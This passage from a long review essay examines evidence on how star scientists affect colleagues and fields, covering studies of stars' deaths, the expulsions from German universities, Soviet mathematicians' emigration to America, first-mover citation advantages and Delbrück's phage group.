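| Number of papers | −11% | −13% |

Coauthors at a middle distance from the star published about as many papers after the star's death as before. The results hardly changed when Si and Wang excluded papers written with the star.

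The finding that only close coauthors lost quality agrees with the larger loss that Azoulay and colleagues found among people working on the same topics. But it is less secure than it looks in the table. Everyone in the sample lost a star at some point, so there was no separate group of unaffected scientists for comparison. Si and Wang also drew the boundaries between close, middle and distant after plotting the results, although other boundaries gave similar results. When they tried three other measures of distance, the losses among close coauthors mostly disappeared. They calculated that this would happen if the other measures put many pairs in the wrong group. That explanation is plausible, but the result still depends on a single measure.

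The loss of quantity among distant coauthors remained under all three alternatives. But a formal test for the U-shape was inconclusive (p = 0.16), so the evidence that both ends lose more than the middle comes mainly from comparing the three groups.

### How much output a star's death removes

For a star with 47 coauthors, a loss of 5% to 8% per coauthor adds up to about 2.4 to 3.8 times the yearly output of an average coauthor. These coauthors were productive. They had published 88 papers each on average by the time of the star's death, and more than a quarter of them belonged to the elite pool themselves.

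This may be more than the star's own output. The stars had published 140 papers on average, 1.6 times as many as their coauthors, and were about eight years further into their careers. Even the lower total of 2.4, which covers only papers written without the star, is greater than 1.6. If the sum is right, more than half of the output lost when a star dies would not have appeared on the star's own publication list.

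But some of the assumptions behind the sum make it too high. It counts a paper once for each of the star's coauthors on it, so a lost paper by three of them counts as three. The sum also uses the 5% to 8% as if it were exact, although the confidence interval for papers without the star would allow a total as low as 0.3. It leaves out any work by others that made up for the loss, and the coauthors' grants and journal space may have gone to scientists who had never worked with the star.

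Other assumptions make the sum too low. Azoulay and colleagues counted only coauthors at American medical schools whose names they could match to one person. For the heart researcher Jeffrey Isner, they found 355 possible matches and discarded half as ambiguous. Si and Wang, who were not limited to one country's medical schools, found 147 coauthors per star. One can't simply multiply 147 by 8%, because the additional coauthors may have had weaker ties to the star, but 47 is clearly an undercount. The sum also leaves out students and everything the coauthors had already learned.

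For the same reason, it is not an estimate of how much a star adds over a career. Azoulay and colleagues point out that such an estimate would require knowing how the field would have developed without the star, and say they could think of no experiment that would reveal this.

### Helpful and merely productive scientists

All seven criteria for the elite pool are based on a scientist's own achievements. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) examined whether the scientists who achieve the most are also the ones who help others most. Oettl measured helpfulness using the acknowledgements in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*, where authors thank colleagues for advice, materials or technical work. He counted scientists as helpful if they were in the top 20% for acknowledgements in any year, and as highly productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and impact-weighted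 papers.

Classifying scientists by productivity and helpfulness gives four types. All-stars are productive and helpful, lone wolves are productive but not especially helpful, mavens are helpful but not especially productive, and nonstars are neither. Oettl identified 149 immunologists who had died and matched each to a similar one who had not. He then tracked their coauthors' output, excluding papers written with the person who died.

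Coauthors' quality-weighted output fell by 16% after the death of an all-star and by 14% after the death of a maven, compared with what happened after the death of a nonstar. Their papers declined in quality but not in number. Oettl could not distinguish the effect of a lone wolf's death from that of a nonstar's. The deaths of scientists who had helped through criticism and advice had a larger effect than the deaths of those who had shared materials or run tests, perhaps because a coauthor can keep using a cell line after the scientist who shared it dies but can no longer ask a dead scientist for advice.

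Oettl also reports coauthors' average output before and after the deaths, without any adjustment for age or year. Changes in these averages show where the result comes from:

| Type of scientist | Number who died | Average citations | Growth in output, coauthors of those who died | Growth in output, coauthors of the controls | Ratio of the two, as a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | 35 | 4,905 | 36% | 69% | −19% |
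| Maven | 28 | 977 | 38% | 51% | −8% |
| Lone wolf | 17 | 2,107 | 51% | 31% | +16% |
| Nonstar | 69 | 495 | 72% | 72% | 0% |

Output grew in every group because most coauthors were still building their careers, but it grew much less after an all-star died and somewhat less after a maven died.

The all-stars had more than twice as many citations as the lone wolves, so the difference in how their deaths affected coauthors' output could reflect how good the scientists were as well as how helpful. The mavens are better evidence for helpfulness, because they had far fewer citations than the lone wolves, yet their deaths seem to have hurt coauthors' output more.

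The sample included only 17 lone wolves, so a few unusual cases could have hidden a real loss among their coauthors. Oettl could not confirm that the deaths were sudden, though the scientists' own output had not declined beforehand. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect measure of help, since authors sometimes thank powerful people to flatter them. Even so, Oettl's results are a reason not to treat a long publication list as a sign that someone improves other people's work.

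### Losing an ordinary collaborator

The loss of any collaborator might reduce a scientist's output, so showing that stars are special requires comparing their deaths with the deaths of ordinary researchers. Azoulay and colleagues had no ordinary researchers in their sample. Because coauthors of the less-cited stars lost little output, Azoulay and colleagues inferred that the deaths of "humdrum" scientists would not have had a similar effect. But this inference extends a weak statistical trend among the top 5% of scientists to the other 95%.

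Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, studied ordinary collaborators by linking American patents to tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These inventors had applied for an average of 2.5 patents each, close to the 2.3 average for all American inventors. The researchers paired each of them with a living inventor of the same age and number of patent applications, then compared the dead inventors' 14,150 co-inventors with the living inventors' 13,350.

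Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower. The deaths of unusually successful inventors did more damage, but they did not account for the average effect, so losing an ordinary collaborator can also hurt a great deal. Disruption of the firm didn't explain the effect either, judging by coworkers who had never patented with the inventor who died.

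The 15% is the loss after eight years, while the 8% for star scientists is an average over all the years after the death, so the two figures don't show that ordinary inventors matter more to their partners than star scientists do. The 15% also consists largely of lost joint work. When Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the dead inventor, the effect was much smaller, though it did not vanish. The loss was larger for people who had worked together more. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to what they call team-specific capital, the skills and habits that two people develop over several projects and cannot take to a new partner.

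The loss to star scientists' coauthors was different, because most of it remained after Azoulay and colleagues excluded joint papers, and it hardly depended on how much or how recently the coauthors had worked with the star. Oettl counted only work done without the person who died, and by that measure coauthors of nonstars did exactly as well as the controls. People probably lose joint projects when any regular collaborator dies, whatever that person's standing, while only some scientists also improve what their colleagues do without them. This interpretation combines evidence on inventors and immunologists, and one part of it depends on unadjusted averages for 69 deaths, so it needs a direct test in a single field.

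Stars also have more collaborators than ordinary researchers. Inventors who died left three co-inventors on average, so a 15% loss for each adds up to less than half of one co-inventor's output. The corresponding total for a star scientist is 3.8 coauthors' output, even though the loss per coauthor is smaller. Patents and papers are not directly comparable, but most of that gap comes from the number of collaborators. Some of a star's collaborators came from heading a large laboratory, and another scientist in the same position might have acquired many of them too.

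## What happens to fields and departments when leading scientists are lost

A star scientist's collaborators publish less after the star dies, but the field as a whole may not. Other people can take up the problems, grants and journal space that the star and the collaborators no longer use. A funder who cares about progress on a subject needs to know how much of the loss these other people make up.

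In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) measured what happens to a subfield in the American life sciences when a leading scientist dies, by counting everyone's papers in the subfields where that scientist had worked. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds.

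### Subfields after a star's death

They began with 12,935 elite scientists, chosen by nearly the same criteria as in *Superstar Extinction*, and found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. About half of them died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly. A scientist who expects to die soon could arrange for a favoured colleague to take over, but the main results were similar for both groups.

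In the life sciences, the last author of a paper is usually the head of the laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues defined a subfield around each paper on which a star was last author in the five years before death. The subfield consists of the articles that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, lists as related to that paper. PubMed's algorithm compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and does not use authors or references. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he has 12 subfields. One consists of the 72 articles related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores.

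This gave 3,076 subfields. They are very narrow, with about 76 articles each by the time of the star's death. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star share no articles.

For each of the stars' papers, Azoulay and colleagues looked for control papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations and a living elite scientist of similar age as last author. One control for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C from the biophysicist Alan Perelson's laboratory. The articles related to the control papers formed 31,142 control subfields. Output in these subfields had followed the same path as in the stars' subfields until the deaths.

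After a star died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield relative to the controls, while people who had never published with the star published 8.6% more. Both changes grew over time, and after five years the increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. The number of NIH grants behind the papers fell by 23% for collaborators and rose by 12% for everyone else.

The fall of 20.7% is consistent with the 5% to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*, because it counts only papers in one narrow subfield, while the smaller figure covers everything a collaborator writes. Suppose a collaborator publishes ten papers a year, three of them in the star's subfields. Losing a fifth of those three lowers total output by 6%. The loss would be smaller if the collaborator wrote more on other subjects instead.

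Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so their decline removed about 2% of the total, while the rise among everyone else added nearly 8%. By this arithmetic, the decline offset less than a third of the rise, although Azoulay and colleagues write that it largely offset the newcomers' additional output. The direct estimate for all authors is a rise of 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 11%.

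These totals leave out the star's own papers. If the star had been writing more than about one paper for every 20 by other people, the subfield's total output would have fallen. The gain is also small in absolute terms. People who had never worked with the star published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so an 8.6% increase is about one extra paper every three and a half years.

### Who moved in

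Azoulay and colleagues measured how much of each author's earlier work belonged to the star's subfield. They found that the additional papers came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing there before, not from the star's old competitors. Few of these newcomers were beginners, and most were established researchers who moved in from other subjects.

Their papers were also unusually successful. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations among all biomedical papers of the same year:

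| Citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all the growth was in the most-cited quarter. The estimate for the top 1% is imprecise (confidence interval 17% to 61%), but the pattern is consistent across the table.

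Citation counts may somewhat overstate the quality of these papers. A newcomer who brings a method from one subject to another can collect citations from readers in both, even if the paper is no better than an insider's. The newcomers seem to have done this. They published on topics close to the centre of the subfield, but all of the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within it, and the number of these rose by 14%. They also drew on more recent research.

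The newcomers did not necessarily overturn the star's work. Papers that cited the star also became more common, though their number grew only half as fast as the number that did not. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether later authors who cited a newcomer's paper stopped citing the older work it built on, and found no sign of a radical break from that work.

### Why newcomers had stayed away

It is puzzling that outside scientists who could write such successful papers in a subfield waited until a star died to do so. The simplest explanation, that stars used their power to keep others out, fails because too few of them held such power to produce the result. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal.

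Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure at all. In subfields where the star had more citations than the median star, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the star's death, against 4% in the rest. When they split the subfields by the star's NIH funding instead, the rises were 18% where the star had more funding and 1% where the star had less. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance could easily explain the gap between the citation groups, but probably not the gap between the funding groups.

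Entry also varied with the colleagues the star left behind. Among the more-cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH review panels and fell by 8% where more of them had, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Newcomers also seem to have been less common where collaborators held more of the subfield's grants, where its members mostly wrote papers with one another, and where their work focused tightly on the same topics. Many of these differences are not significant on their own. Azoulay and colleagues describe them as correlations, because subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

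The same results could arise even if the star deterred nobody. A well-funded laboratory solves many of the problems in its area and wins much of the grant money. When it closes, more unsolved problems and more money are left for others, but if the star's collaborators are strong, they take most of both. So entry would again be greatest after the death of a well-funded star with weak collaborators. The newcomers' high citation counts are some evidence for deterrence, since people who only picked up leftover problems would probably not have produced so many of the most-cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues also found the most growth where the star's own programme had been losing momentum, which is consistent with either explanation.

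The results only partly support Planck's remark, which was about an older generation that resists new ideas. The stars who died youngest account for most of the effect, and the subfields of those who died at an advanced age grew little.

### Professors expelled from German universities

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Unlike deaths, which remove one scientist at a time, the dismissals removed several leading people at once from some departments and none from others. About 18% of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts within two years, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study the effects on students, colleagues and whole departments separately. The government did not choose whom to dismiss based on how well their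 students or colleagues were doing, so comparing departments is close to an experiment.

Doctoral students' careers suffered when their departments lost professors. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared mathematics students in such departments with students elsewhere. A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. The effects were largest for students of the most cited professors.

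Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Professors who kept their posts were as productive after losing colleagues as those in departments that lost none, even when the lost colleagues were outstanding. *Superstar Extinction* likewise found no clear extra loss of output among coauthors who worked at the star's own institution.

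An early version of *Peer Effects in Science* reported that losing good coauthors reduced professors' output, wherever the coauthors worked. It also suggested that students and professors fared so differently because established professors have contacts in other places, while doctoral students depend on the people in their own department.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected departments' output. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run, while losing 10% of its buildings temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others.

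A department could decline for a long time even if the colleagues who stayed were just as productive as before, because its output also depends on the people who left and whoever replaces them. Waldinger concludes that stars matter so much because they attract other successful scientists, so a department that loses its stars goes on to make weaker appointments. The same government also influenced those appointments for the next 12 years, which could account for part of the decline. The comparison with buildings might have a different result today, when much research needs far more expensive equipment.

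Hiring a star, by contrast, improves later appointments. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied evolutionary biology departments that recruited one. An earlier version, *Why Stars Matter*, reported that the existing staff did not become more productive overall. Those who worked on subjects related to the star's did, but the others became less productive. The main benefit was that later hires were better, especially at middle-ranking universities.

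A university benefits from better recruits, but science as a whole may not, because those recruits would otherwise have worked somewhere else. Similarly, the decline of a German department does not measure what the world lost, because many of the expelled scientists continued their research abroad.

In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from new people entering those fields, not from higher productivity among the inventors already working in them.

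Newcomers therefore entered fields both when stars died and when stars arrived. These findings are compatible if a star's effect on others changes over time. The émigré chemists brought knowledge that few Americans had, which created opportunities for others. The American life scientists had already spread their knowledge by the time they died, and their laboratories occupied subfields that others could have worked in.

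### Soviet mathematicians in America

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the early 1990s turned out less well for the Americans in their fields. For decades the Soviet government had restricted contact with the West, and mathematicians on the two sides specialised in different subjects. In the 1980s, Soviet authors wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans.

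Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied 29,392 mathematicians already working in America. They measured how closely each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, and compared people with high and low overlap before and after 1992. If new ideas mattered most, those with high overlap should have gained, since they were best placed to use Soviet results.

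After 1992, the output of an American mathematician whose subjects correlated perfectly with the Soviet mix fell by 0.13 papers a year relative to that of one with a correlation of zero. Over 17 years this adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published. This loss applies only to a hypothetical person with complete overlap, although Borjas and Doran describe it as the loss to the average American. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3%.

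The losses were much larger among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap. Borjas and Doran used publication records from before 1992 to predict how many papers each group would publish per year from 1992 to 1999:

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
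| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| All Americans and the Soviet émigrés | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

The predictions are not very reliable, because their percentage error was largest for the group least connected to Soviet mathematics. A second calculation, based on all the data up to 2008, puts the loss in the most affected quarter at 14%. It also puts the combined output of Americans and émigrés 4% higher than it would have been without the influx. Neither change in the total is significantly different from zero, nor is the corresponding 4% gain in citations. So the émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote, and there is no good evidence that the total grew.

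The number of American papers in the most-cited tenth also fell, by about 18% in the quarter with the most overlap. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré saw no such decline, but they saw no increase either. They may also have been better mathematicians to begin with, since émigrés could choose their coauthors.

Borjas and Doran's main explanation is that the number of research posts hardly changed. PhD-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994, and the number fell in the leading departments. Citizens of Eastern European countries or the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in 1991–92. People without permanent posts were hurt most. Among mathematicians in their first ten years of publishing, those whose work overlapped completely with Soviet work were roughly three times as likely to stop publishing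 in any given year as those whose work did not overlap at all. Overlap had no clear effect on mathematicians with longer careers.

Journal pages were also limited, as was the time leading mathematicians had to read new work. To separate competition for jobs from competition for journal space, Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis country by country. Mathematicians with high overlap lost more where more émigrés had arrived and where they published mainly in journals that took many papers from abroad. These two factors explain about 80% of the variation among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, but ten data points are weak evidence. Across 26 countries, they explain between 17% and 37%.

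Students of the émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only 3% of American doctoral students had a Soviet adviser. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects published less after 1992, and Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that this loss outweighed the gain. Able students may also have sought out the émigrés, so the teaching may not account for all of the gain.

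In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who had stayed in the Soviet Union. They again found strong competition between people who worked on the same ideas, and benefits from working directly with a good collaborator.

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because a leading scientist helps students and coauthors but competes with everyone else who works on the same problems. After a star's death in the life sciences, coauthors published less in the star's subfields and other people published more. When the Soviet mathematicians arrived, their rivals produced less, while their coauthors and students did comparatively well. Professors in a German department were often neither coauthors nor close rivals of the colleagues they lost, which would explain why their output did not change.

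The number of available places also matters. American mathematics had a nearly fixed number of posts, so each arrival displaced someone. The émigré chemists affected patenting, which has no such limit. A company can hire another inventor if the work is profitable, and one patent does not take up space that another needs.

### From a field to all of science

None of these studies estimates a star's net effect on knowledge, because each leaves out some of the people who gained or lost:

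| Event | Output counted | Change | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a star | Collaborators' papers on all subjects | 5–8% lower | Everyone who never worked with the star |
| Death of a star | Other people's papers in the star's subfields | About 5% higher, uncertain | The star's own papers, and work that newcomers gave up elsewhere |
| Expulsion | Careers of doctoral students | Much worse | Students whom the expelled professors taught abroad |
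| Expulsion | Papers by professors who remained | No change | Work of the expelled professors and their successors |
| Expulsion | Output of the whole department | Lower for decades | Work the expelled professors did abroad |
| Arrival of Soviet mathematicians | Papers by mathematicians in America | No clear change | Losses in the Soviet Union, and what displaced Americans did instead |

Azoulay and colleagues came closest to a full account because they also checked the newcomers' total output, which did not rise. The papers newcomers wrote in a dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. If nobody else did that other work, science as a whole lost the star's papers and some of the collaborators' papers, even though the star's own subfields may have grown.

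Fewer papers don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since the newcomers' papers were highly cited and may have been worth more than the ones they replaced. But the check on total output counted only papers and grants, so it can't show whether the newcomers did better work than they would have done elsewhere.

Where posts and journal pages are fixed, even a complete count of papers would reveal little, because the total would stay about the same whoever arrived or left. A brilliant mathematician would appear to add nothing, though the theorems people proved would be different. Borjas and Doran admit that they could not compare the long-run value of the émigrés' theorems with that of the theorems displaced Americans would have proved, which might have become the basis for more important work.

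We also can't learn from a star's death how the subfield would have developed if the star had never worked in it, and the star may have created the subfield that the newcomers entered. Azoulay and colleagues think it likely that most stars do more good than harm over their careers, and that control by a few people can even help a new field by letting its members build on shared assumptions for a while. If so, the results from settled fields may not carry over to young ones.

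## Individuals in the early years of scientific fields

The studies of star scientists' deaths all come from fields with well-established methods. Azoulay and colleagues describe academic biomedicine as a domain of normal science, Kuhn's term for research within a settled framework. They date this from the "central dogma" of molecular biology, which describes how genetic information flows through living things. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay said that even the successful newcomers who entered a field after a star's death probably changed the consensus gradually, without starting a new paradigm.

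A similar study of a new field would be difficult, because a new field has few leading scientists and rarely loses one. The evidence on young fields is less direct, and consists of citations to a field's first papers, counts of authors at different stages, and histories of fields that succeeded.

### The advantage of being early

The physicist Mark Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, used Price's model of cumulative advantage in citations. Each new paper cites m earlier ones on average. The chance that it cites a particular paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and r is a constant that gives uncited papers a chance. Once n papers exist, these weights add up to n(m + r), so each further publication brings a paper m(k + r)/(n(m + r)) citations on average. The i-th paper starts with none, and by the time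 there are n papers it has an average of

k = r[(n/i)^β − 1], where β = m/(m + r).

The formula does not depend on a paper's content. With Newman's later estimates (r = 6.38 and β = 0.78), the 10th paper in a field of 1,000 would have about 227 citations and the 500th about five. Early papers also keep their lead because they continue to attract citations faster than later ones.

Newman tested this on 2,407 physics papers about networks, published between 1998 and 2008. He chose r and β to match the overall distribution of citations, then checked whether the formula predicted how citations varied with publication order. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. The formula gives about 125 for the first tenth and 22 for the second, so the earliest papers had a large advantage, but a somewhat smaller one than the model predicts.

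His sample makes the effect look slightly larger than it is. He built it from five well-cited early papers and everything that cited them, so it was certain to include a few very successful papers. One of them, with 2,623 citations, raises the average for the first tenth by 11 citations per paper. Without it, the first tenth would still have about three and a half times as many citations per paper as the second.

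Newman found an early advantage of similar size over 24 years of research on strange matter, a topic in particle physics. He found none in research on adult neural stem cells, where citations rose only in proportion to a paper's age. He thinks this is because the work belonged to an older literature on neural stem cells, so its first papers already had competitors. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the data, and three fields are too few to test it.

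A fourth case is the first paper in a field. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compares the founding paper on scale-free networks with 692 later papers on the subject. The founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers suggests, close to the 9.46 that Simon's model predicts.

The first papers in a field may also contain its best ideas, so these results don't show that content is irrelevant. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) comes closer to separating the effect of timing from that of content by comparing pairs of similar physics papers. The earlier paper tended to get more citations, though part of the difference may be because it had longer to collect them.

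Newman also suggested correcting for this by comparing each paper only with others from about the same time. By this measure, the most successful network papers were spread fairly evenly over the ten years. One from 2006 with only 63 citations ranked slightly above the one with 2,623. Five years later, in *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013), he checked the 50 papers the method had ranked highest. They had since received 15 times as many new citations as papers that had started with the same number. Anyone comparing researchers in a young field could use the same correction, although it predicts only citations.

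### Concentration over a field's life

Early arrival also affects how many papers people have. If a field had grown by the same percentage every year for a long time, nobody left, and everyone published one paper a year, each person's total would be the number of years since they joined. These totals would follow an exponential distribution, so the top 10% of people would have 33% of the papers and the top 1% would have 6%, whatever the growth rate. These shares are close to those for the established Brazilian researchers, even though everyone in the hypothetical field is equally productive.

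Wagner-Döbler and Berg (1995), in *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods*, found a strong effect of this kind in mathematical logic between 1874 and 1990. When they compared only authors active for the same number of years, Lotka's pattern vanished. The exponent was higher when the period cut off many careers. Rapid growth strengthened this effect because it brought in many new authors with few papers. By this measure, an expanding field should look less concentrated than a stagnant one.

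Pulgarín (2012), in *Dependence of Lotka's law parameters on the scientific area*, reports the opposite. He estimated exponents for ten subjects, each in three countries, and compared 2000–2004 with 2005–2009. The exponent fell in 13 of the 16 subject-country combinations where the number of papers at least doubled, but in only seven of the other 14. In Brazilian dentistry, for example, the number of papers more than tripled and the exponent fell from 2.57 to 2.20.

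Neither result settles how concentrated a new field is. Pulgarín studied only old subjects that were growing in a particular country. His exponents also mostly reflect how much the average author published in the period (the correlation is −0.89). In 28 of the 30 combinations, the exponent for the full decade was lower than for either half, as Wagner-Döbler and Berg would expect when the period counted cuts off fewer careers. Careers in a new field are still short, so comparing its exponent with an old field's would be misleading unless both counts covered careers of similar length.

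Collaboration changes in a regular way as fields grow. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight fields from their beginnings. At first researchers worked in small, unconnected groups, and later most belonged to one large network of coauthors. A leading scientist in a very new field may therefore strongly influence one group but have little influence on the others.

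For citations there is much more data. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The leading papers had a firmer hold on larger fields:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
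| Typical time for a paper to reach the most-cited 0.1%, if it ever does | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Papers that displace earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

The measure in the last row is based on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work it drew on. Citations were also more concentrated in larger fields. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

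Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many papers fall back on the ones they know, and that many new ideas at once prevent any single one from spreading. But large fields are usually also older, so another possible explanation is that small, new fields try many approaches until they settle on a good one, which then lets them grow. Chu and Evans could not rule this out in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, but they compared the same subject at different sizes, adjusting for the passage of time. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25 per tenfold increase, so well over half of the apparent effect of size comes from other differences between subjects and periods.

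Newman's finding that early papers have a lasting advantage is compatible with Chu and Evans's finding that the leading papers change most in small fields. A newcomer may be able to change what everyone reads while a field is small, and the leading work may become hard to displace later. A small subject, with 1,000 papers a year, also need not be new, and most subjects contain specialties of different ages.

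Early choices of subject can be just as persistent. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that biologists still neglect highly promising human genes that they already have the technology to study. One possible reason is that the knowledge and materials available from earlier work favour the genes that people studied first.

### The phage group

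None of these counts can show whether a particular person started a field. The best-known case for the view that one person can do so is Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who turned to biology and led the phage group, one of the founding groups of molecular biology. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) used the group to study how new specialties form.

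Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Deep Reads*, a history of molecular genetics, Delbrück learned of their importance in a chance conversation while visiting the California Institute of Technology. Phages multiply within half an hour, which made them convenient for studying how living things reproduce. At the end of 1940, Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was working on phage in New York. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Luria later thought that the two of them had probably been the only ones approaching phage as a problem in molecular biology.

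Their most famous experiment tested why some bacteria survive a phage attack. Contact with phage might make a few bacteria resistant, or a few might already be resistant because of a mutation. Luria realized that if contact caused resistance, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant bacteria, apart from sampling error. If mutations caused it, the numbers should vary widely, because an early mutation leaves many descendants. He wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory. The results clearly supported mutation, and their 1943 paper became the starting point of bacterial genetics.

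In 1943 they recruited Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, and the three formed the core of the group. Delbrück did much of the organising. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated an agreement to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. In 1945 he started an annual summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, with an entrance test in mathematics.

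National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* reports that only eight people came to the phage group's first formal meeting in 1947. About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, but 30 is still a large number compared with the eight people at the 1947 meeting.

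A lot depended on Delbrück, but also on others. Luria had the idea for the resistance experiment and probably for the course too. Milislav Demerec, the director at Cold Spring Harbor, made the course possible, and Delbrück was its principal instructor for only the first three of the 26 times it ran. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half of Delbrück's salary so that he had time for biology. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969, which Caltech described as honouring, perhaps above all, Delbrück's unifying influence on the field.

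Delbrück's next project provides a rough comparison. In the early 1950s he turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, hoping to learn how living things sense the world. He again led a group and organised summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than 100 people, but the fungus never became nearly as important to biology as phage. The same leader using similar methods had far less effect the second time, so the phage group's success must have owed much to the choice of problem and the timing. Meanwhile, the phage courses and meetings continued for decades without his full attention.

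Histories of the group can also exaggerate how much a field owes to its founders. *Blue Skies and Bench Space* traces virtually all lines of teacher and student in American molecular biology back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. But chance can make some lineages much larger than others even when the founders are equally good. Suppose a field starts with eight people and every newcomer learns from a randomly chosen member. In the long run, the largest lineage will on average contain 34% of the field and the smallest less than 2%.

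The claim about lineages also leaves out part of the field's origins. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* credits the revolution in molecular biology to two groups that hardly exchanged information, Delbrück's group and a group of chemists led by Arthur Kornberg. Historians chose to study the phage group because it succeeded. The *Social Research Glossary* from Quality Research International summarises Mullins's theory of how specialties develop, in which success depends on having a research programme and most groups fail.

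### Discoveries that several people make

If a field's founder had not made a discovery, someone else might soon have made it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Phage is another example, since Frederick Twort and Félix d'Hérelle both claimed to have discovered it.

Merton, who named the Matthew effect, later examined 264 cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently. He thought there would have been many more such cases if other scientists had not stopped working on a problem once someone published the solution. He accepted that some scientists are exceptional, but saw a genius as someone who makes many discoveries that different scientists would otherwise have made. Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least 32 discoveries that a total of 30 other scientists also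 made independently. On this view, Kelvin did the work of many people, but others would have made most of his discoveries without him.

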